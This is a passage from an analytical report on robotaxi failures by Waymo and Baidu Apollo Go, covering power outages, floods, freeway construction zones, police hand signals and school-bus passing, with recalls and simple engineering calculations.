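| 10% | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2 | 80 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2 | 400 | 19 |

In the second row, the company is 30 assistants short, but the average wait is still under two minutes, too short to count in Waymo's total of long stops. Blockages as long as those that night require slow answers or another problem. Answers may well have been slower than usual, because an assistant has more to check at a jammed junction without working traffic lights.

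*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, lists other possible causes. The company may have sorted and assigned requests badly, making delays longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. The cars may also have rejected the advice they received. Pictures from the night also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A blocked car cannot move even when its own answer arrives, so staff would have to free the cars in the right order. Smith calls these explanations speculation, and Waymo has not published enough data to test them.

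Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. A company director told the hearing that cars notified of a regional outage no longer need to send requests at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the formula, this brings *p* close to zero, but it does not reduce requests about other problems, such as a blocked lane.

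### What kind of failure it was

In the power cut, Waymo's cars mishandled a situation inside their operational design domain (ODD). Waymo counted dark traffic signals as a condition the cars could handle, and the cars generally recognised them. The problem was a rule that each car must sometimes wait for a human. Waymo introduced the rule when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

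An operational design domain could correctly include traffic signals that have lost power but not specify how many cars can encounter them at once before remote staff fall behind. An operator could set such a limit for its fleet and withdraw cars as the number encountering dark signals approaches it.

Smith objects that a system arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4, if it stops in a live lane where a human driver would not and waits there for help.

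Waymo described the outage to the CPUC as a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that it was not an edge case because "California loses power all the time." The scale of the outage supports Waymo's description, since few outages darken a third of a large city. But the weakness of Waymo's hotline was already known. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers called five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, according to the SFMTA.

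### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Another mass stoppage happened three months later in Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis. Police began receiving reports of stationary cars at about 9 pm, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan". Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of elevated ring roads, with fast traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out.

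In a video cited by Reuters, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt and preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", which does not explain what failed.

Press accounts are more specific but less reliable. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, published in July 2026 by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and were programmed to stop where they were when that happened. It gives no source for the claim. It also reports several rear-end crashes, which do not appear in the police finding.

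The cloud explanation has a little support. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car displayed a message saying that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the SOS button, and a customer-service agent blamed a "network fault". The article also cites unnamed industry insiders who suspected that a safety self-check had stopped the cars. Both explanations could be true, since a lost connection could trigger a self-check. But a faulty software update or a failed server could produce the same messages, so the cause remains unproven.

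If the cars did stop because they lost their connection, the fault was a harmful fallback. A robotaxi whose sensors and onboard computer still worked should have been able to leave the ring road, or at least reach its edge, before stopping. A draft Chinese national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection with their own systems. If something else failed inside the cars, stopping in the lane may have been the best they could do.

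An event outside the company disrupted San Francisco's cars, and the jam took hours to build up. In Wuhan, no outside event is known, which suggests that the cause was something the cars shared within Baidu's system. A fault in a shared map can have the same effect. FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go had earlier suspended its Wuhan service because of one.

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings across Wuhan on 1 April. In August, users reported that they could hail its cars again in some outer districts, though in Caidian, one of these districts, they waited a long time without getting a car. The city centre remained excluded. By early September, Baidu had not published a cause or a list of repairs, but its new user terms listed network faults and power failures among the risks that passengers accept.

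### Crowds and fireworks

Crowds can trap robotaxis even when the signals work. On 4 July 2026, people gathered in San Francisco's Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, to watch fireworks launched from the bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. One car carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire. Nobody was injured in either incident.

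Many people nearby lost phone service, so the cars may also have lost their connections. Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that Waymo's few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once even with a working network. No published evidence shows how many of the cars had requested help or lost their connection.

Lurie complained in a letter to the state that the cars had stopped in travel lanes and blocked key streets. Uber, which competes with Waymo for riders in the city, also blamed it for many of the obstructions. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup games successfully, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). The reply implies that Waymo regards big crowds as within its limits, which would make this another case of mishandling conditions inside the ODD. This failure is also harder to excuse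 than the one during the power cut, because the date, place and likely crowd were known in advance. Waymo could have kept most of its cars out of the Presidio that evening.

### Attacks on cars

During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company withdrew its service from the affected area. Better perception or planning would have done little to protect those cars, because an ADS brakes for people in its path, so anyone can trap a car by standing in front of it. An operator's best protection against a hostile crowd is to stop sending cars to the area, which requires learning about the trouble quickly.

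Withdrawing the fleet does not help with unpredictable attacks. Late one night in May 2026, two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo car in San Francisco's Marina district while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. He told the Chronicle that for about ten minutes he could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen. Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack.

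A human driver might have sounded the horn, reversed or edged forward. Allowing a robotaxi to push past people would be dangerous, because it could mistake a confused pedestrian for an attacker. Letting passengers sound the horn, or answering calls about attacks before routine ones, carries much less risk. Waymo normally tells passengers in a stranded car to stay seated with their belts on, though they are free to get out. This advice is sensible in moving traffic, but less sensible when an attacker is breaking the window.

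### Human drivers get stuck too

Defenders of robotaxis reply that human drivers also cause gridlock in such events. The power cut jammed San Francisco's streets well beyond the places where Waymo cars stopped, and police had to direct traffic. The underground stations at Powell Street and Civic Center closed, and Muni and Central Subway trains stopped running, according to Mass Transit's *Holiday S.F. power outage disrupts trains, leaves Waymos stalled on darkened streets*. The SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage. On 4 July, the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge would have caused long queues even without robotaxis.

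This is a good reply to the claim that Waymo caused the gridlock, but it is less convincing about the blocked ambulance and fire engine, because a human driver can usually pull over as soon as a firefighter asks. With a robotaxi, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive the car away. During the power cut, callers to the hotline that should have sped this up mostly waited on hold.

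Tesla told the CPUC that its ride-hailing cars in San Francisco, which human drivers operate with driver assistance, completed their trips without interruption during the power cut. Tesla is a competitor and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because a human driver can cross a dark junction without anyone's confirmation. A firmer comparison would need a count of the human-driven cars that blocked emergency vehicles that night, which the city's filing does not include.

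## Floods, ice and snow

In early April 2026, an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater at a junction in San Antonio, Texas. On the night of 20 April, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in the city, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. Waymo needed most of a day to retrieve it, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

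San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain on 20 April, and two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo had paused its San Francisco service because of a similar warning on 25 December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. A similar pause in San Antonio would have kept the car off the road, unless the warnings came too late.

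### The recall

The accident on 20 April led to the recall mentioned earlier, which covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's automated driving system. These vehicles may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car in San Antonio did this on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit.

Waymo left the report's field for the cause of the defect blank. One plausible reason for the link with higher speeds is that a faster car has to judge the water from further away. A car needs about 50 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 22 metres from 25 mph, using the earlier stopping-distance formula with a half-second delay and a wet-road friction coefficient of 0.4. A car that stops on a fast road is also more likely to be hit from behind, so the developers may have made the planner less likely to stop there.

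Slowing down makes sense if the car can still stop or reverse once it finds out how deep the water is. But a car can lose its grip quite suddenly. It floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car. Treating the car as a watertight box with a mass of 2.2 tonnes and a flat underside of 8 square metres, that happens when the water reaches

*2,200 kg / (1,000 kg/m³ × 8 m²) ≈ 0.28 m*

above the underside, or about 43 centimetres above the road if the car has 15 centimetres of ground clearance. The tyres lose grip well before that, because the water already carries part of the car's weight, and a current can then push the car sideways at any driving speed.

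On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) to exclude what its report to NHTSA calls "additional operating conditions" with an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. This implies that the ODD had previously included those conditions. The ODD was therefore too wide, and the car also mishandled the water after detecting it.

### Why limits came before a software fix

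The interim remedy used weather controls to restrict when the cars could drive and map changes to restrict where they could drive. Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy.

Waymo probably introduced the new limits first because they were quicker to apply. It applied them to all affected vehicles on 20 April, four days before its safety board decided to conduct a recall. Changing the planner takes longer because engineers have to check that the cars don't start braking for harmless puddles on fast roads. They also have few recordings of deep water to test it on, and the car's sensors can detect the water's surface without revealing its depth.

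Map exclusions work best at known low points, where moderate rain can produce very deep water. Suppose 50 millimetres of rain falls on one hectare of streets that drain into an underpass with an area of 200 square metres. The 500 cubic metres of runoff would fill the underpass to a depth of 2.5 metres if the drains were blocked. If the drains removed 80% of the water, it would still be 50 centimetres deep. An ODD that limits only rainfall would not account for most of this difference, because the depth also depends on the drains and the shape of the ground.

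On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company had not described the recall remedy and had to file an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so. In late November, the Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), still reported only that Waymo had said it was working on the additional software safeguards.

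### Atlanta, 20 May

The interim limits failed in Atlanta a month after Waymo introduced them. More than 2 inches (51 millimetres) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. An empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it, according to Quartz (2026). Footage showed one car in water almost up to its headlights.

Waymo said that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. On this account, Waymo had a limit for such weather but did not detect in time that the weather had exceeded it. A rule that withdraws cars when a flash flood warning is issued might have prevented the San Antonio accident, but it would not have helped in Atlanta.

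The best independent account comes from Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), who was riding in another Waymo car that afternoon. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took her two and a half hours. The car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. It pulled out by itself after five to ten minutes.
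- Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, which held more water, although other cars were getting through more easily on the left. An agent reversed it out again.

Knudsen described the agent's intervention as manual. A passenger cannot easily tell whether an agent is driving the car or only suggesting a path.

Her account suggests that the recall described the problem too narrowly, since it includes a church car park, which is not a higher-speed road, and a car that entered water without slowing down. Either the perception system failed to detect the water on that road or the planner treated it as shallow enough to cross, and only the car's logs could show which. The first incident also shows that a fallback can make things worse, because the car got into more difficulty while looking for a safe place to stop.

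Waymo said one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. Knudsen's car got stuck three times but eventually drove away without a tow, so it would not count as a recovery. As with the power cut in San Francisco, counting only the cars that staff had to retrieve understates how often the service failed.

The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding from something other than weather, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. Weather alerts and the fleet's weather controls would not help in that case, so the car would have to recognise the water and respond to it.

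### San Francisco, 18 November

Waymo had more warning of the storm that reached San Francisco on 18 November. A spokesperson said the company had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars in service, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain that day, nearly its average for all of November.

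*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20 am in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the only passable lanes. Another car was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended its service at about 11 am. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five cars stranded in flooded streets.

Passengers reported both single long stops and repeated ones. Amy Gutiérrez's car stopped at a flooded junction, where other drivers honked at it, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane. Edward Frazer wrote that he had spent an hour and a half travelling between two districts in the east of the city. His car had pulled over more than ten times at flooded streets, and he could no longer reach customer support.

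The cars on Oak Street and in Frazer's account stopped for water, whereas the error in San Antonio was driving into it. Waymo may have made the planner more cautious, but a few accounts from one morning are not enough to establish that, and the Bayshore car may have made the same error as in San Antonio.

Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but the remaining cars handle water no better. If Waymo had halved the fleet, it could have expected about half as many stranded cars, each blocking a street for as long as before. The main error was keeping part of the service running, because Waymo knew about the storm and evidently treated it as within its limits. Some cars also stopped in harmful places once they reached flooded streets.

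Human drivers misjudged the water too. Firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater near Bayshore Boulevard at about 10:35 am.

### When should a car stop?

Whether a planner should stop for water on the road depends on how likely the water is to be too deep and how much harm each mistake would do. A planner that never stops will eventually drive into deep water, but stopping for every puddle blocks traffic.

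Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep to cross, *S* the cost of stopping for shallow water, and *D* the cost of entering deep water. The two right decisions, crossing shallow water and stopping for deep water, count as costing nothing. The expected cost is then *pD* for driving on and (1 − *p*)*S* for stopping. The car should stop when

*pD > (1 − p)S*, which gives *p > S / (S + D)*

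Suppose a needless stop costs $200 in delays and staff time, and driving an empty car into deep water costs $100,000. The car should then stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds 200/100,200, or about 0.2%, so it should stop even if it is 99.5% sure that the water is shallow. If a passenger's life is at risk and the assumed cost of entering deep water is $2 million, the threshold falls to about 0.01%.

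A low threshold for stopping produces many needless stops, because most puddles are harmless. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 puddles, of which 10 are too deep to cross. If its perception system flags half of the deep puddles as dangerous, but also 10% of the shallow ones, it flags 5 deep puddles and 999 shallow ones.

| Rule | Needless stops | Cars in deep water | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
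| Never stop | 0 | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| Always stop | 9,990 | 0 | $1,998,000 |
| Stop when flagged | 999 | 5 | $699,800 |

Stopping whenever the detector flags a puddle is the rule that costs the least, but it causes about 200 needless stops for every deep puddle it catches and misses half of the deep ones. A better detector would reduce both errors, while changing the threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other.

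The right rule also changes with the weather. Suppose that during a cloudburst one puddle in 50 is too deep. Even when the perception system flags nothing, the probability of deep water is then about 1.1%, more than five times the threshold, so the car should stop at every flooded stretch, at an average cost of $196 per stop. A trip with ten such stops, like Frazer's, would cost about $2,000, far more than the fare, so it would be cheaper not to run it.

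Stops also cost more when many cars stop at once, because the cars can block ambulances and the remote staff fall behind. If each needless stop costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and the car should drive into unflagged water despite the 1.1% risk. The average cost per flooded stretch rises to about $1,500. Neither stopping nor driving on is then a good option, which is a strong argument for withdrawing the fleet early.

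The formula leaves out some useful alternatives. If the car can turn around before it reaches the water, doing so does much less harm than blocking a lane. The car can also judge the depth by watching other vehicles. Under the bridge in Atlanta, the traffic moving through the left-hand lane was evidence that the water there was shallow enough, though a lorry can cross water that would stop a car.

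### Suspending service before or after the flood

To withdraw a fleet early, an operator must decide before anyone knows how bad the flooding will be. Waymo has sometimes suspended service in advance and sometimes waited until cars were stuck. After the Atlanta flood, it paused service in six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). In Dallas and Houston, it paused service because severe weather was forecast. The table lists its main suspensions for storms and floods since September 2025.

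| Start | Area | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Phoenix | Storm in which cars carrying passengers got stuck | Three days |
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Less than two days |
| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio | Car swept into a creek | At least a month |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in floodwater | One week |
| May 2026 | Dallas and Houston | Severe weather forecast | About a week at most |
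| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars stuck in floodwater | One day |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides | Several days planned |

About a week after the Atlanta flood, Waymo resumed service in the last of the cities where it had suspended it in May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The longest suspension was in San Antonio, where service was still paused on 22 May (Claims Journal, 2026), although Waymo's cars had returned to the streets without passengers earlier that month.

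As in the December power cut, suspending rides did not clear the streets of robotaxis. On the night of 18 November, some empty Waymo cars drove through San Francisco to reach charging stations while rides were suspended. Both cars that floodwater trapped in San Antonio were also empty. To avoid blocked streets, an operator has to restrict empty trips as well as passenger bookings.

Five days after the November flood, Waymo closed its Bay Area service at 4 am, before the next storm arrived. The company had discussed the forecast with the city for several days. By the time it closed, the expected rain and wind were weaker than Lurie had first warned, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*. The pause was still reasonable because the city expected some of the highest tides on record, which can flood low streets without any rain. But an operator that always withdraws before a possible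 flood will sometimes close for a mild storm.

### Snow and ice

These suspensions all followed rain, floods or forecasts of them, so they show little about how driverless cars handle winter roads. Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026. In late November it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times. It has therefore carried passengers through Denver snow for a few months at most, if at all.

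The newspaper also reports that Waymo's new Ojai taxis "are built to perform better under adverse conditions". This describes the aim of the design, not a test result. A convincing test would compare the new cars with the older ones on the same snowy roads and count how often each skidded, got stuck or needed help. Better sensors alone would not show that the new cars perform better, because a car that detects the road perfectly can still slide.

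On ice, stopping can be as dangerous as driving on. With a friction coefficient of 0.1 and a half-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 105 metres to stop on level ground, five times as far as on dry asphalt. Going downhill, gravity cancels part of the braking. On a 5% slope the distance is about

*13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 9.81 × (0.1 − 0.05)) ≈ 204 metres*

On an icy slope steeper than 10%, the brakes cannot hold the car. A car that stops in its lane as a fallback could slide into a junction, so the planner needs to choose a level place to stop before the car reaches the slope. The vehicles behind have the same poor grip, so a sudden stop is also more likely to cause a rear-end collision.

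Ice is also hard to recognise from a distance, because a thin layer can look like a wet road. A car can estimate grip from how its wheels slip when it brakes or accelerates, but this measures only the road underneath it. A bridge ahead may be frozen while the street leading to it is just wet. The planner can use air temperature and reports from other cars in the fleet to help slow the car before it reaches the bridge.

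Operators can plan to withdraw a fleet more easily for snow than for a flash flood, because forecasters can usually predict a large winter storm further ahead than a local cloudburst. However, ice can remain on side streets for days after the snow stops. Rain closed Waymo's San Francisco service for one day, 18 November, but if Waymo closed in Denver whenever some streets were icy, it could be shut for much of the winter. It will therefore need either cars that can drive on ice or a reliable way to keep them on cleared roads.

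## Road works, police direction, school buses and crash scenes

Road crews close lanes with cones and signs, police stop traffic with a raised hand, and school bus drivers stop it with flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from the side of the bus. These temporary instructions override the map, even when nothing solid blocks the way. American guidance on temporary traffic control lets crews place cones up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a straight closure where the speed limit is 65 mph. A planner that treats cones only as objects to avoid could easily drive between them into the closed lane, which on a freeway is often the emptiest one.

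### Freeway works and the June recall

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, starting with Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists one car doing this on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

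On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, who was riding a Waymo home to San Francisco that month, said the car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. The car then left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo gave him three free rides, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

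In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of its fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo said the cars that entered the construction zone in May had failed to recognise it, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The second reason is a planner that ranks its options badly. Suppose a planner gives a path 50 penalty points for entering a coned-off lane and 80 for passing close to a swerving lorry. Faced with those two options, it will choose the closed lane. Raising the first penalty to 500 would keep the car out, even when a lorry sheds its load and the closed lane is the only escape. The right penalty depends on whether anyone is working in the lane, which the car may not be able to see from a distance.

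The two reasons correspond to different faults. If Waymo's ODD excluded active construction zones, a car that failed to recognise one left the ODD without detecting it. A car that recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else mishandled the situation. Waymo did not tell NHTSA how many of the seven cars entered for each reason.

The new software recognises freeway works better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and give remote assistants more ways to help a car that enters one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

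### November's incidents and California's freeway ban

The fix failed that autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, as Rivers describes.

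A traffic break is difficult for a planner because the road beyond the patrol cars is clear, so overtaking looks sensible if the planner treats them as ordinary slow vehicles. As far as Waymo's public statements show, it did not exclude traffic breaks when it offered freeway rides, so the car probably mishandled a situation within its ODD. Only the logs could show whether the car failed to recognise the police or recognised them but misinterpreted what they wanted.

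On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It announced the decision six days later. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman also pointed to the similar incidents of 18 May, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News reports that the DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

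On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. The first, 26E086, covers closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers, it lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three happened after the traffic break and before the ban, so Waymo was still running driverless cars on freeways. At the end of November, Waymo had no software remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. The second recall, 26E087, covers hand signals.

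Press reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 4,488 for each. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, mentions a report that gives 3,871. The lower figure is almost certainly left over from the June recall, which covered 3,871 cars, all fifth-generation, whereas the November recalls also include the sixth generation.

Waymo's main defence is that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is relevant, but 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk is low. If each entry into a closed lane had a probability *q* of causing a collision, the chance of 11 entries without one would be (1 − *q*)¹¹, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 24%. The record is compatible with anything from almost no risk to a collision in about one entry in four. The people most at risk are workers on foot,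 who have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

The entries also came in clusters, with five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. This would be expected of cars that run the same software, because a closure that misleads one will probably mislead the next. But an operator, unlike human drivers, can also block a closure for the whole fleet after the first entry. If all the cars on each of those days had met the same closure, this would have kept out 14 of the 18. The real number would be smaller, since there may have been several closures and some cars may have arrived only seconds apart. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the three cars near Burlingame entered on separate occasions, which suggests that a fast alert could have stopped at least one of them.

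Waymo improved its handling of planned closures after cars missed ramp signs in April, but in May cars drove between cones. In June it improved its recognition of construction zones, but in the autumn cars entered closed lanes again. Waymo has not published enough about the autumn incidents to show whether the June software failed at the same task or the closures looked different. In *Fail2Drive*, a simulated planner reacted to cones but not to a warning sign, which shows how a change in appearance could cause such a failure.

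### The pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, a Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, China, with a passenger inside. Residents helped her climb out with a ladder, and she was unhurt.

A pit is harder for lidar to detect than a wall. Suppose the lidar is on the roof at height *h*, and a pit of length *w* begins at a distance *d* ahead of the car. A pulse that just clears the near edge drops by *h/d* for every metre it travels, so it strikes the far wall at a depth of

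*wh/d*

below the road. With *h* = 2 metres and *w* = 4 metres, the car can see only the top 27 centimetres of the far wall from 30 metres away. The whole pit takes up less than half a degree of the lidar's vertical view. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about two of them go into the hole. From 15 metres the pit covers about 1.6 degrees, or eight beams, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop on dry asphalt.

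Smooth water also leaves a gap in lidar data, so a car that braked for every small gap would stop for many harmless puddles. A driverless car therefore depends heavily on the fence, cones or signs around a pit. If these were in place in Chongqing, the car failed to recognise them or misjudged what they meant. If they were missing, the site was also dangerous for human drivers, although a car with an up-to-date map of road works could still have avoided it.

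The fault is hard to classify without Baidu's ODD and the car's logs. It was most likely an undetected exit if Baidu excluded deep excavations from the ODD, or mishandling inside the ODD if Baidu expected the car to drive around them. A harmful fallback is unlikely unless the car was already trying to pull over when it fell.

### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo's hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. According to the fullest account, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

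The car recognized the signal but did not keep following it. An officer may raise a hand for only a second, but the instruction holds until the officer gives another one, so the planner has to store it even when the perception system no longer detects anyone there. A red light is easier to handle because it stays visible until it changes, and the planner can check it continuously.

Officers walk away without waving every car on, so a car that obeyed a stop signal until it was waved on would block the junction. A reasonable compromise is for the car to stay stopped when the officer goes out of sight, and to request help from a remote assistant if the officer does not reappear. This would add to the requests that overwhelm remote staff in a power cut, when police are directing traffic at many junctions at once.

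Waymo evidently expected its cars to follow hand signals, so in this collision the car mishandled a situation inside its ODD. The company rolled out a software update between mid-September and 6 November, and filed the recall almost two weeks later. The Straits Times reports that Waymo says both November recalls are meant to strengthen how its cars handle these situations.

### How cars came to pass school buses

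American states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. It noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and concluded that similar earlier incidents were likely.

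Waymo traced the fault to software released on 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August software changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users intended to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the system then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the path.

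The car mishandled a situation inside its ODD, and the failure resembles the freeway fault. The car had stopped for the bus, but a lower-priority rule overrode the reason for stopping. The failure also shows why testing each part of an ADS separately is not enough. A change to prediction exposed a conflict between two planning rules that had caused no known trouble before. To catch it before release, engineers would have needed a closed-loop test in which a school bus stayed stopped long enough for the car to treat the bus as blocking the way.

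Waymo updated its cars' software between 5 and 17 November 2025. It decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software by then. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions. It also told the public that the new software performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

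The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed that Waymo had solved the problem. It had recorded 19 violations, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because the update began on 5 November and took 12 days to reach every car, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. That can't explain the violations in 2026, which happened after every car had received the update.

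### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

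The November software fix could not have prevented this violation by itself, because the car stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer. The fault was again mishandling inside the ODD, but this time a human made the decisive error, and Waymo's procedure allowed the car to pass the bus on the basis of that one answer. A school bus usually leaves within a minute or two, so a better procedure would have the car wait until the arm folds in or the bus moves, whatever the assistant says. A second assistant could also check each "No". If each independently made mistakes 1% of the time, both would be wrong in one case in 10,000, but two people looking at the same poor video are likely to make the same mistake.

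Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's argument that its cars should be compared with people rather than with perfection. But one stop is too small a sample for a proper comparison, which would require the number of stopped buses that Waymo cars and human drivers each encountered and the share they passed.

### Did the recall work?

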